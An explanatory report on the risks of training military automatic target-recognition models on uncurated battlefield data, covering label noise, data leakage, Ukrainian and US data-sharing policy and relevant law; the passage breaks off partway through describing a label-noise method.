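# Risks of training military AI on uncurated operational data under time pressure

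## What is operational data, and how does it become a target-recognition system?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as a type of vehicle. Older systems relied on features that people designed by hand, while current ones learn from examples, so their performance depends heavily on which examples they get. Armed forces already hold an enormous number of possible examples in their operational data, which consists of sensor recordings and other records made during military operations for purposes other than training a model. Making these records into good training data requires curation, which means selecting, labelling, checking, balancing and documenting the data before anyone trains or tests a model on it. Curation is slow. A force that skips part of it to meet a deadline gets its model sooner, but faults left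 in the data can carry over into the model.

Ukraine is a well-documented example of this conversion. Its forces pool drone video and other reports in DELTA, a cloud-based battle management system, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), a notice from NATO's communications agency, NCIA. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, most of them from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry used these frames to train a detector that now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's account, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. People have annotated the frames, but they began as footage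 that crews shot in order to fight, and every step between the camera and the detector has affected the data.

### From the camera to the archive

The Avengers data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, a UK government press release of August 2026 on British access to the platform. A daylight (optical) camera records reflected light, so it shows colour, markings and shape roughly as the eye would, but very little at night. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so a running engine stands out against cold ground at any hour. Paint and markings don't show, however, and a vehicle that has stood idle overnight can be hard to tell from the field around it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*,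 from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fog, rain and snow weaken both kinds of sensor.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud and darkness because it illuminates the ground with its own radio pulses. A moving aircraft, drone or satellite sends out the pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. The image maps echo strength and looks little like a photograph. Metal edges and corners show up as bright points, smooth ground stays dark, and a vehicle casts a radar shadow because it blocks the beam. The bright points move when the vehicle turns slightly.

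People choose where to point these sensors. Crews fly where a commander expects the enemy, so an archive tends to hold plenty of contested tree lines and much less of the quiet farmland and ordinary traffic on which a detector might later raise false alarms. Jamming probably leaves further gaps, since it cuts video links most often where electronic warfare is heaviest. The American programme Project Maven, which began in 2017 with object detection in drone video, built its dataset from operations in Africa and the Middle East. A former official told CSIS, for *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, that the labelled data suited clear desert skies and that performance dropped over snow.

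An encoder then compresses the video to fit through a radio link and onto a server, permanently discarding fine detail. In *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the ministry centre that built DELTA, list damage from cloud streaming and compression among the difficulties of combat video. For *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) encoded 50 surveillance videos at five quality levels and ran the same detector on each. Moderate compression made the files much smaller without harming detection. Heavy compression harmed detection, especially in complex scenes with poor light and fast-moving targets, and retraining the detector on compressed images recovered very little of the loss. A truck that fills a few pixels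 of a drone's frame has less detail to lose than the people, bikes and vehicles in that surveillance footage.

Storage also causes a less visible loss of metadata, such as each file's time, place, altitude, camera and flight. Developers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press, for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), that battlefield data varies widely in quality and is often scattered across databases and units. Even published datasets have such gaps. HIT-UAV, a public set of 2,898 thermal drone frames, does not record which flight each frame came from. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) had to reconstruct 39 recording blocks from the frame numbers, and had no flight logs to check the result against. Without such metadata, a developer cannot easily tell whether two frames show the same vehicle, or which regions and seasons the archive lacks.

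Operational data recorded for one purpose can later prove useful for another. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* recounts that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, began as a way to show the feeds of nearby drone crews on one screen, and its use for AI came later. By December 2024 it had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews, its founder told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint. In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo (2025) give the example of a drone company that routinely logs its flights and finds that the logs also record how enemy jamming disrupts the link. They observe that battle rarely yields complete, consistent data. They also think models that learn from such variable data can become more robust, which is a fair argument for using it.

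### From the archive to labelled examples

A camera may record 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are almost the same picture, so developers label only a sample. The sample reflects what they were looking for. For a public test set, Kostiv and colleagues searched Telegram, X and YouTube for drone videos that showed two or more vehicles, because they were studying how to tell vehicles apart over time. They collected 119 videos, 86% of them from summer.

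Annotators label the data with the answers the system should learn to give. They can name a whole image ("military base"), draw a box around each object and name it, or trace the object's outline pixel by pixel. These choices affect two tasks that are easy to confuse. *Detection* is finding whether and where an object of interest is present, so missing a tank or putting a box around a haystack is a detection error. *Classification* is identifying what kind of object it is, and a system that labels a tank "truck" has made a classification error. Many systems do both and then track the object from frame to frame, and a test of one task gives little information about performance on the others.

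Labels also limit which objects a model can learn to tell apart. The test set from Kostiv and colleagues has three classes: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. Tanks, artillery and air defence systems are all labelled heavily armoured. That may be enough for an analyst watching road traffic, but a model trained only on those labels can't learn to distinguish a tank from a missile launcher. Labels borrowed from another system also bring in that system's errors. For instance, researchers can use global ship-tracking records to label ships in radar images, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that label noise (wrong names, boxes or statuses) remains a serious problem in such sets.

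Automatic labelling, though tempting, can produce worse training data than labelling by hand. Kostiv and colleagues labelled drone footage with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program that outlines objects. It often outlined patches of background texture and missed small, blurry vehicles. On their test videos, their tracker confused one vehicle with another 572 times when trained on the automatic labels and 471 times when trained on hand-drawn boxes.

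*Raw* data is the recording as stored. *Labelled* data has names and boxes attached, which may be wrong. *Curated* data has also been selected, checked and balanced, and comes with a record of its origin. A dataset can have good labels without meeting the other requirements for curation. In June 2026 the American firm Enabled Intelligence began offering labelled and validated imagery from what its chief executive called half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. The chief executive did not tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from (*Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026), so an outsider cannot judge what it covers.

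### Training, and how to count the errors

During training, a neural network predicts boxes and class names for a batch of labelled frames. The training program measures how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The program checks the predictions only against the labels, so a wrong label affects the weights just as a right one does. The network can also use anything in the frame that helps predict the label, including the ground beside the vehicle.

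Developers test the model on examples they kept out of training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test contains 100 real targets and 900 other things, such as tractors, wrecks and shadows.

| | Reported as a target | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets, here 90 of 900, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are real targets, here 70 of 160, or about 44%. Precision depends on how common real targets are where the system is used. If the same system is moved to a quiet sector with 10 real targets among 1,000 objects, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it will report 7 real targets and 99 false ones, and its precision will fall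 below 7%.

Every detector gives its reports a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a report counts. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also increases false alarms. Recall is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the Ukrainian ministry announced its 70% figure without giving a false-alarm figure or describing the test. At 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day.

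The false-alarm rate is hard to calculate for whole video frames because any patch of ground could count as a non-target, so there is no natural total to divide by. Researchers often count false alarms per frame instead. They also need rules for what counts as a hit, and the same detector would get different results under different rules. Venkat and Anjali, who study drones that search for missing people, accept a report if it falls inside the labelled box or within 1.5 pixels of its edge, and they do not count a second report of the same person as a false alarm.

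### Why a random split inflates the score

Developers usually set test examples aside by drawing them at random from the whole collection. That works for unrelated photographs, but with video it may put one frame in the training set and the next, a thirtieth of a second later, in the test set. Both frames show the same vehicle, the same tree beside it and the same light, so a network that has in effect memorised the scene will score well without having learned much about vehicles. Specialists call this leakage, and it can happen without exact copies. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones.

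Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured the effect on VisDrone, a public set of about 10,000 images from 288 drone videos. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which summarizes precision and recall over many thresholds on a scale of 0 to 100. With a random split, a small detector scored 38.0 on the frames held back for validation but only 29.1 on a separate test set. When they instead kept similar scenes on the same side of the split, the validation score dropped to 30.6 and the test score was 29.2. The detector performed about equally well on the test set either way, but with the random split, the validation score overstated that performance by nearly nine points. A much larger detector had a smaller gap under random splitting, scoring 56.0 on validation and 50.0 on the test set.

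Venkat and Anjali found a steeper drop on the thermal frames of HIT-UAV. All 39 recording blocks they reconstructed had frames in both the published training and test sets. On that split, their small detector reached a recall of 32.7%. When they held out whole blocks, recall fell to 12.3%, even though the detector raised more false alarms per frame. They call the comparison exploratory and do not attribute the whole difference to leakage. In a repackaged version of a mountain search dataset, they found that 66 of the 103 published test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images.

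A random split estimates how well the model would do on more footage from the same flights. A force that plans to send drones over new ground needs to test the model on whole flights or locations held out of training, which requires metadata that operational archives often lack.

Deployment can also change the kind of images the model receives. The ministry describes some drones that steer themselves over the final distance to a target an operator has picked, and others that enter an assigned area and find a target themselves. If the model runs on board, it may receive images directly from the camera, whereas many of its training frames came from a compressed video stream. Only a test on footage from the drone itself would show whether this difference affects the model's performance.

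### Two radar collections that stand in for operational data

Outsiders can run few of these checks on a military archive. Even Ukraine's partners train their models without direct access to the sensitive databases, as the ministry explained in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. Much of the public evidence on how training data shapes target recognition therefore comes from research collections. Two sets of radar images are most relevant here. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is an American set from the 1990s that more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still use. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR to replace it. The table is based on their comparison. The depression angle is the angle between the horizontal and the sensor's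 line of sight to the ground.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1995 | 2025 |
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Images | 14,557 | 194,324 |
| Surroundings | grass | city, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Position in the image | centred | randomly offset |
| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Finest detail | 0.3 m | 0.12–0.15 m |

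MSTAR is a little less varied than it looks in the table. Its makers recorded vehicles on three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them, and most were taken at 15° or 17°. ATRNet-STAR is also uneven, since only 11 of its 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes.

Both are research collections, not operational data. For ATRNet-STAR, the team placed the vehicles at set distances from one another, flew the radar over them in dry weather, and took the labels from its own deployment records and from optical reference images. An intelligence analyst who labels a blurred shape in a tree line has no such records. No enemy hid or faked any of the vehicles in either collection. Experiments on these collections can show that a fault arises and how it works, but only people with access to a military archive can measure how large the same fault is there.

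## Why do armed forces train on the data they already have?

A force that wants clean training data could stage its own collection, as Liu and colleagues did for ATRNet-STAR. Advocates of training on operational data argue that a country at war can't spend nearly two years collecting data this way, and that nobody can stage the most important examples.

### The case for speed

Staged collections mostly show intact vehicles standing where researchers put them. Combat footage shows burnt-out hulls beside working vehicles, guns under netting and branches, and drivers trying to escape, and the picture breaks up as a drone flies into jamming. A model trained only on staged images would not be exposed to these conditions until it was used in combat.

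Jamming is also a major reason Ukraine wants these models so badly. Electronic warfare and other countermeasures defeat a large share of drone missions, most often by breaking the radio link between pilot and drone. A drone that can follow a target on its own doesn't need that link. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that developers of such drones need data like Ukraine's millions of hours of footage of strikes and of targets trying to evade them. In their view, exercises and simulation can't reproduce a live battlefield on this scale, and synthetic (computer-generated) data is improving quickly but is no substitute yet. They see a similar shortage of data for large language models, which armed forces increasingly use to rank targets but which were trained mostly on the open internet.

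The enemy also changes, so a dataset that takes a year to curate describes the enemy as it was at least a year ago. When Ukraine opened its data to developers in March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that the country had to defeat Russia in every technological cycle, and the Ministry of Defence promised developers continuously updated data. Steckler and Winter-Levy likewise warn that battlefield data loses value as a conflict changes character.

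Delay can also kill people. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a second data service, Brave1 Dataroom, which started with drones that intercept other drones. According to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, mass drone attacks make autonomy critically important. A detector that finds only some of the incoming drones can still help stop a few that would have hit a power station or a block of flats, and a better detector next spring would come too late for people killed this winter. This argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm, as when an interceptor is wasted chasing a bird. It is weaker for strike drones, because one that mistakes a tractor for a gun carriage may kill a farmer.

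These arguments support using combat data, but they don't settle the point in dispute, which is how much checking is worth the delay. A force can agree that combat footage is hard to replace and goes out of date, and still check labels and record where each file came from. Ukraine does some of this work. Fedorov called high-quality data the key to autonomy, and Steckler and Winter-Levy list labels from operators with combat experience as one of the archive's strengths.

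### The US memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made speed its official policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The law firm Holland & Knight's briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), says that this memorandum and two others from the same day set an agenda at "wartime speed". Hegseth lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among America's core asymmetric advantages, along with its computing power, AI companies and capital markets, and adds that no other military can replicate this data.

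The size of this advantage depends on what the next war is like. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that American combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against much weaker opponents, while the Pentagon worries most about a conventional war with heavy drone use. Project Maven had a small version of this problem when its models, trained on desert footage, performed worse over snow. The services also fail to keep much of what their sensors produce. US warships generate about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and Steckler and Winter-Levy quote the chief technology officer of the US Naval Surface Forces as saying that the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of it.

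Hegseth's remedy is to widen access to data. Every military department and component had 30 days to send the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, an up-to-date catalogue of its data, its system interfaces and the ways to access them. Intelligence data gets parallel treatment. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to users who have a security clearance and a valid purpose, as long as this is consistent with security guidelines. An organisation that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days to the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the Deputy Secretary. In a speech at SpaceX three days after the memorandum, Hegseth complained that too much data was "stranded" in separate databases and called data hoarding a national security risk, as Lopez reports in *War Department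 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

These rules give whoever holds the data an incentive to release it. An officer who could once delay a request must now justify a refusal to senior officials, but can hand over the files without explanation. The officer may know that an old automatic tool produced many of the labels, or that the footage covers only one valley in summer, but the memorandum does not require anyone to record this.

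Hegseth also orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. This could mean removing whatever delays testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that test and evaluation is itself one of the obstacles. In the speech, Hegseth used almost the same wording and said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. Much will depend on how officials use the new Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that don't come from statute. These could include rules that keep developers waiting months for a test range, as well as requirements to test at all.

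In the memorandum, Hegseth tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, and a detector that had learned to recognise the field instead of the tank would be misaligned in that sense. But the surrounding sentences are about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant offices and plans that don't yet fit together. The memorandum gives no evidence for the comparison in either sense, and the balance of risks is surely different for a chatbot that drafts letters than for a drone that picks targets.

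The Air Force has since issued its own plan under the memorandum. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader "to dismantle barriers" and to get AI to operators.

### How Ukraine shares its battlefield data

Ukraine gives developers less direct access to data than the American memorandum allows, and its defence ministry prepares more of it for them. On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets approved organisations train, configure and test AI models on the ministry's software. A company applies by letter, the ministry reviews the application within 30 days, and they then sign a non-exclusive agreement, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Asters. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Nobody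 may extract, copy or pass on the footage. Foreign defence ministries can join under a treaty or an access agreement.

The main platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million annotated frames. About 30 Ukrainian companies use it, and the first international agreement covers 12 British ones, according to iPress' *Україна відкриває союзникам доступ до бойових даних для розробки зброї зі ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *New York Times* report from November 2026. Developers train their models in an isolated computing environment on cloud servers outside Ukraine. In return for access, they must give the Ukrainian military licences for the software they make with the data. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to protect people who are still fighting, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). Ukraine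 announced a similar arrangement with Germany in April 2026, covering data from DELTA and other military systems, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

Brave1 Dataroom runs alongside Avengers Labs and uses software from the American company Palantir. It began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. It has more users, as the title of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* indicates. The ministry wants to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as soon as possible.

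Descriptions of the archive's size vary widely. The ministry counts 5 million frames, iPress refers to more than 5 million videos, and DW reports more than 2 million hours of footage, with over five terabytes arriving every day. DW also describes direct access to the footage, which the terms of the resolution rule out. The hours could plausibly measure the raw recordings and the frames only the labelled part. If so, and if both figures are right, describe the same archive, and the cameras record 30 frames a second, then people have labelled about one frame in 43,000, or one for every 24 minutes of video. That may be enough, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but with so few labelled, the choice of frames strongly affects what the models learn.

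Central control has mixed effects on data quality. When the ministry corrects a label, every model that companies train afterwards benefits, but a systematic mistake by the ministry also reaches all of them. Developers would struggle to find such a mistake because they can't take the footage away and have someone else check it. By the time the data is released, it has lost some of the freshness that makes it attractive. Removing identifying details may also remove the times and places that a developer needs to split the data by flight.

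Partners also want to use the data far from where Ukraine collected it. One of the first British pilot projects combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The UK government plans to use the sensor at a defence site to protect bases from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence, and suggests airports, prisons and railways as later customers. A front line in Ukraine and the perimeter of a British base have little in common, so good results in Ukraine would be weak evidence that the sensor works in Britain. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. According to Livingstone, the ministry is particularly interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Those conditions are much closer to the ones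 in the data.

Some advocates of speed have a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Fedorov, who oversaw the creation of Avengers Labs, has left the ministry and founded an investment fund for autonomous military systems. iPress reports that the fund's main investor is Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

Russia now runs a similar service. In October 2026 its defence ministry announced that developers could train military neural networks on footage from first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera, and from other multirotor and fixed-wing drones. More than 40 organisations had already joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its story relies on the ministry's statement. The ministry said the footage had been processed but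 did not explain how, and it gave more detail about encryption and access control. The announcement supports Fedorov's point that Ukraine and Russia are in a race, since Russian developers can now train models on their own side's footage of the same war.

### The rules that still apply

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual act that sets US defence policy, became law three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act. Many push for faster adoption, and others require the Pentagon to write standards.

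In two of the provisions, the US Congress treats training data as a security problem. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security, including standards for testing and auditing systems against corruption and manipulation. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the department buys. The section lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as a supply-chain risk, and the data that contractors must protect includes the data used to build a system. A third provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), is broader and covers how well models perform and how developers document them.

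| Section | What the Secretary must deliver | Deadline | Closest it comes to data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy; report to Congress on current practice | mid-June 2026; 31 August 2026 | Testing and auditing against corruption |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors | Progress report by mid-June 2026 | Protection against data poisoning |
| 1533 | Assessment framework for AI models; assessments of major systems | 1 June 2027; 1 January 2028 | Performance standards, documentation, test procedures |

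The two security provisions are aimed at attackers. A contractor may have broken the rules if an enemy agent changes the labels on a thousand frames, but neither provision clearly applies if a tired annotator makes the same mistakes. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security requirements for contractors against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the law itself reflects some of Hegseth's concern about speed.

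Section 1533 could catch honest mistakes, because an assessor who reads a dataset's documentation and tests the model properly has a fair chance of noticing them. But the act counts an AI system as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department a year, so a target-recognition model used by a few specialised drone units could escape the compulsory assessment, however dangerous its errors. The assessment framework is also due nearly eleven months after early July 2026, when Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations of the memorandum's seven flagship projects.

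Weapons also come under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing, and some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Its brief guidance on training data is that developers should use data sources and methods that others can audit. Because the directive is policy, not statute, on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. Congress has meanwhile tightened its own supervision through section 1061 of the new act, which widens oversight of autonomous weapons, including the legal analysis behind them (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Britain's Ministry of Defence has had its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, since November 2024.

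Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't mention training data, but a lawyer can't review a weapon without knowing how it will behave, and for a model that learned from examples, the main evidence is its test results. If the test frames came from the same flights as the training frames, the lawyer will rely on an inflated score.

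### Do officials measure data quality?

Critics of this policy reply that officials measure access and speed, but nobody measures data quality. Shortly before the defence act passed, Toh (2025) made a related complaint in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, arguing that the act's rules for testing AI in intelligence agencies were thin compared with guidance from 2024.

The critics are largely right about the January memorandum. Hegseth asks the CDAO for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. The CDAO must also rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, track how much people use AI systems, and arrange for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The only benchmark for a model's content concerns "objectivity", which reflects Hegseth's worry about ideological tuning in chatbots. The memorandum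 sets no limit on label errors and no minimum coverage of seasons or terrain, and it does not require anyone to record where training data came from.

Hegseth also wants to measure "mission impact", give operators AI and collect their feedback within days, and let the results decide which projects keep their funding. This offers a reasonable defence of training on existing data, because a model that learned from bad data should then perform badly and lose its funding, whatever anyone thought of the dataset beforehand. It might work for false alarms, since an operator who keeps being shown haystacks flagged as vehicles will complain. Missed targets are harder to detect. If the software overlooks a vehicle, the operator often can't know it was there unless someone reviews the footage or the vehicle opens fire. User feedback will therefore push developers to fix false alarms first, and they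 can do that simply by raising the detection threshold, which makes the software miss more targets.

The companion memorandum on Advana, the Pentagon's data and analytics platform, is a partial exception. It reorganises Advana around a War Data Platform, and *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the intended result as "standardized, secure access to trusted data". This suggests the Pentagon has some interest in data quality, but the summary doesn't explain what would make data trusted. Part of the reorganisation also concerns financial management, and checking that a ledger will pass an audit is different from checking that the boxes drawn around vehicles in drone video are correct.

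Ukraine's published figures have a similar slant, although its ministry talks about quality much more. The ministry reports numbers of frames, video streams and companies, along with a detection rate, but has not published how often its annotators get a label wrong. One developer on Avengers Labs told the *New York Times* that its model had fewer than 5% false positives in training, but iPress notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. It isn't clear whether the 5% is the share of non-targets that the model flagged or the share of its reports that were wrong, and the two can differ widely in a sector with few targets.

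All of this evidence comes from the public record, which is incomplete. Hegseth's memorandum has classified annexes, and a programme office could check its labels carefully without announcing it. Proposals from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 defence act may also help with testing. They would create a central repository of test facilities and other assets, and authorise regional test hubs. Better test sites would expose some data faults, provided that testers don't take their examples from the archive that trained the model. Measuring label quality directly would be cheaper. An office could give a few hundred random frames to a second annotator, without showing the first set of labels, and report how often the two disagree alongside its monthly figures on speed.

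## What do wrong labels do to target recognition?

Besides measuring how often its annotators disagree, an office needs to know how much label error a model can tolerate. That depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. A network can learn a great deal from data in which most labels are wrong if the errors are random, but a much smaller share of wrong labels can mislead it if they are all wrong in the same way.

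### Where the errors come from

Unlike the makers of a research collection, an analyst has no record of what type of vehicle an enemy vehicle is. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* that such a target sends no signal to identify itself, and that radar images have geometric distortion and speckle, a grainy interference pattern. Reading these images takes expert knowledge, so they consider some wrong labels unavoidable in real radar data.

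Ambiguous classes cause errors even when the picture is clear. A self-propelled howitzer has tracks, a turret and a long gun, so a hurried annotator may well label it a tank. Two careful annotators may disagree about whether a burnt-out hull still counts as a tank. A database field usually holds only one answer, so an analyst's "probably a T-72" becomes "T-72", and a developer who trains on the record years later can't tell that the analyst was unsure. Labels for a target's status, such as "hostile" or "destroyed", are even harder to verify. This matters most for systems that nominate people as targets, as Israel's have done.

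*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes badly placed boxes to annotators' fatigue and drifting judgement, and notes that the problem is worst for small or overlapping objects.

The most common error in object-detection data may be a missing label. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four public datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs. They asked people to mark every visible object in three rounds and collected at least 11 opinions on each object's class. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI, although part of the KITTI increase comes from areas that its makers had chosen to ignore. Wrong class labels were much rarer, affecting at most 2.6% of the original objects in any dataset. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden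 or crowded together.

Annotators may overlook a vehicle under netting at the edge of a drone's view. If they leave it unlabelled, it counts as background during training, and the detector learns not to report similar hidden vehicles.

Labelling software also introduces errors, as Kostiv and colleagues found with their automatic labels. Koksal and colleagues examined labelling errors in a public drone-detection dataset in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*. Some developers also use a model's output as new training labels. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) proposes adding a detector's predictions as labels wherever the detector is more than 90% confident and people seem to have missed an object. This can fill real gaps, but if the detector is confidently wrong about haystacks, its mistakes will become labels in the next training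 set.

Having a person approve each suggested label helps less than one might hope, because people tend to accept what is suggested. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO, the annotators chose it 16.8 percentage points more often than without the prompt. The effect was 7 points in Pascal VOC and absent in KITTI, so it seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are. Blurred vehicles in drone video are probably among the more ambiguous objects.

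### Scattered errors and one-sided errors

Label noise is *symmetric* when a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. It is *asymmetric* when annotators confuse a class mainly with particular others, such as the T-62 tank with the similar T-72. The table shows why the difference matters, using the labels on a very large number of T-72 images in a hypothetical recognition task with ten classes.

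| Wrong labels | Errors spread over nine classes | Errors all go to "T-62" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% "T-72", 4.4% for each other class | 60% "T-72", 40% "T-62" |
| 60% | 40% "T-72", 6.7% for each other class | 40% "T-72", 60% "T-62" |
| 80% | 20% "T-72", 8.9% for each other class | 20% "T-72", 80% "T-62" |

If a share α of the examples in each of *K* classes is mislabeled, the remaining 1 − α have the true label. Under symmetric noise, which spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, each wrong label has a share of α/(*K* − 1). The true label is then the most common as long as α is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors go to one wrong class, the true label is the most common only while α is below 50%.

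Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows without bound, provided the noise is symmetric and the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one. This requires no special treatment of the errors. The guarantee weakens when error rates differ between classes. Suppose annotators label 30% of vehicles as background, but only 10% of background patches as vehicles. By a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote for two classes, the trained model's error rate could then be twice the best achievable. Doubling matters little where vehicles stand out clearly, because the best achievable error rate is tiny, but it matters a good deal in a tree line, where vehicles are harder to distinguish from the background.

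Real networks can fail well before these limits because their training data is finite. A network with millions of weights and a few thousand training images can fit every label, including the wrong ones. Early in training, the correct labels have the most influence because they are consistent with one another, so the network learns what T-72s have in common. After that, most of the remaining mismatches between the network's output and the labels come from wrong labels, and further training makes the network memorise those too. The network then misidentifies new images that resemble the mislabelled ones. Stopping training early limits the damage, but a developer needs some reliable labels to judge when to stop.

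### Wrong labels on radar images

Fu and colleagues used MSTAR to test the effect of wrong labels. Their main experiment used 2,747 training images of ten vehicle types, taken at a depression angle of 17°, and 2,425 test images taken at 15°. They changed a share of the training labels and measured accuracy on the test images. For symmetric noise, they changed a label to any other class, and for asymmetric noise, only to one particular similar class.

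With ordinary training, accuracy was 86.4% at 20% symmetric label noise, 77.9% at 40% and 29.1% at 80%. At 80% noise, the true label was still the most common one, but each vehicle type had only about 55 correct labels, whereas the proof assumes unlimited data.

At low rates, asymmetric noise did less harm. Ordinary training scored 94.5% at a noise rate of 20%, probably because labeling a T-62 as a T-72 doesn't make tanks harder to tell from trucks. The score fell to 76.9% at 40% noise and 71.5% at 50%. If half the labels in every class had been swapped, one would expect a score of about 50%, so some classes may not have had their labels swapped.

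Fu and colleagues also compared methods designed to cope with wrong labels. Most of these exploit the tendency of networks to learn correct labels first. They look at each example's *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label. If a network gives "T-72" a probability of 90% and the label is "T-72", the loss is about 0.1. If the label is "T-62", to which the network gives only 5%, the loss is about 3. Early in training, a high loss is therefore a sign that the label may be wrong. The method that Fu and colleagues developed, CLSDF, uses this sign as follows:

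1. Two networks train on all the labels for five passes through the data.
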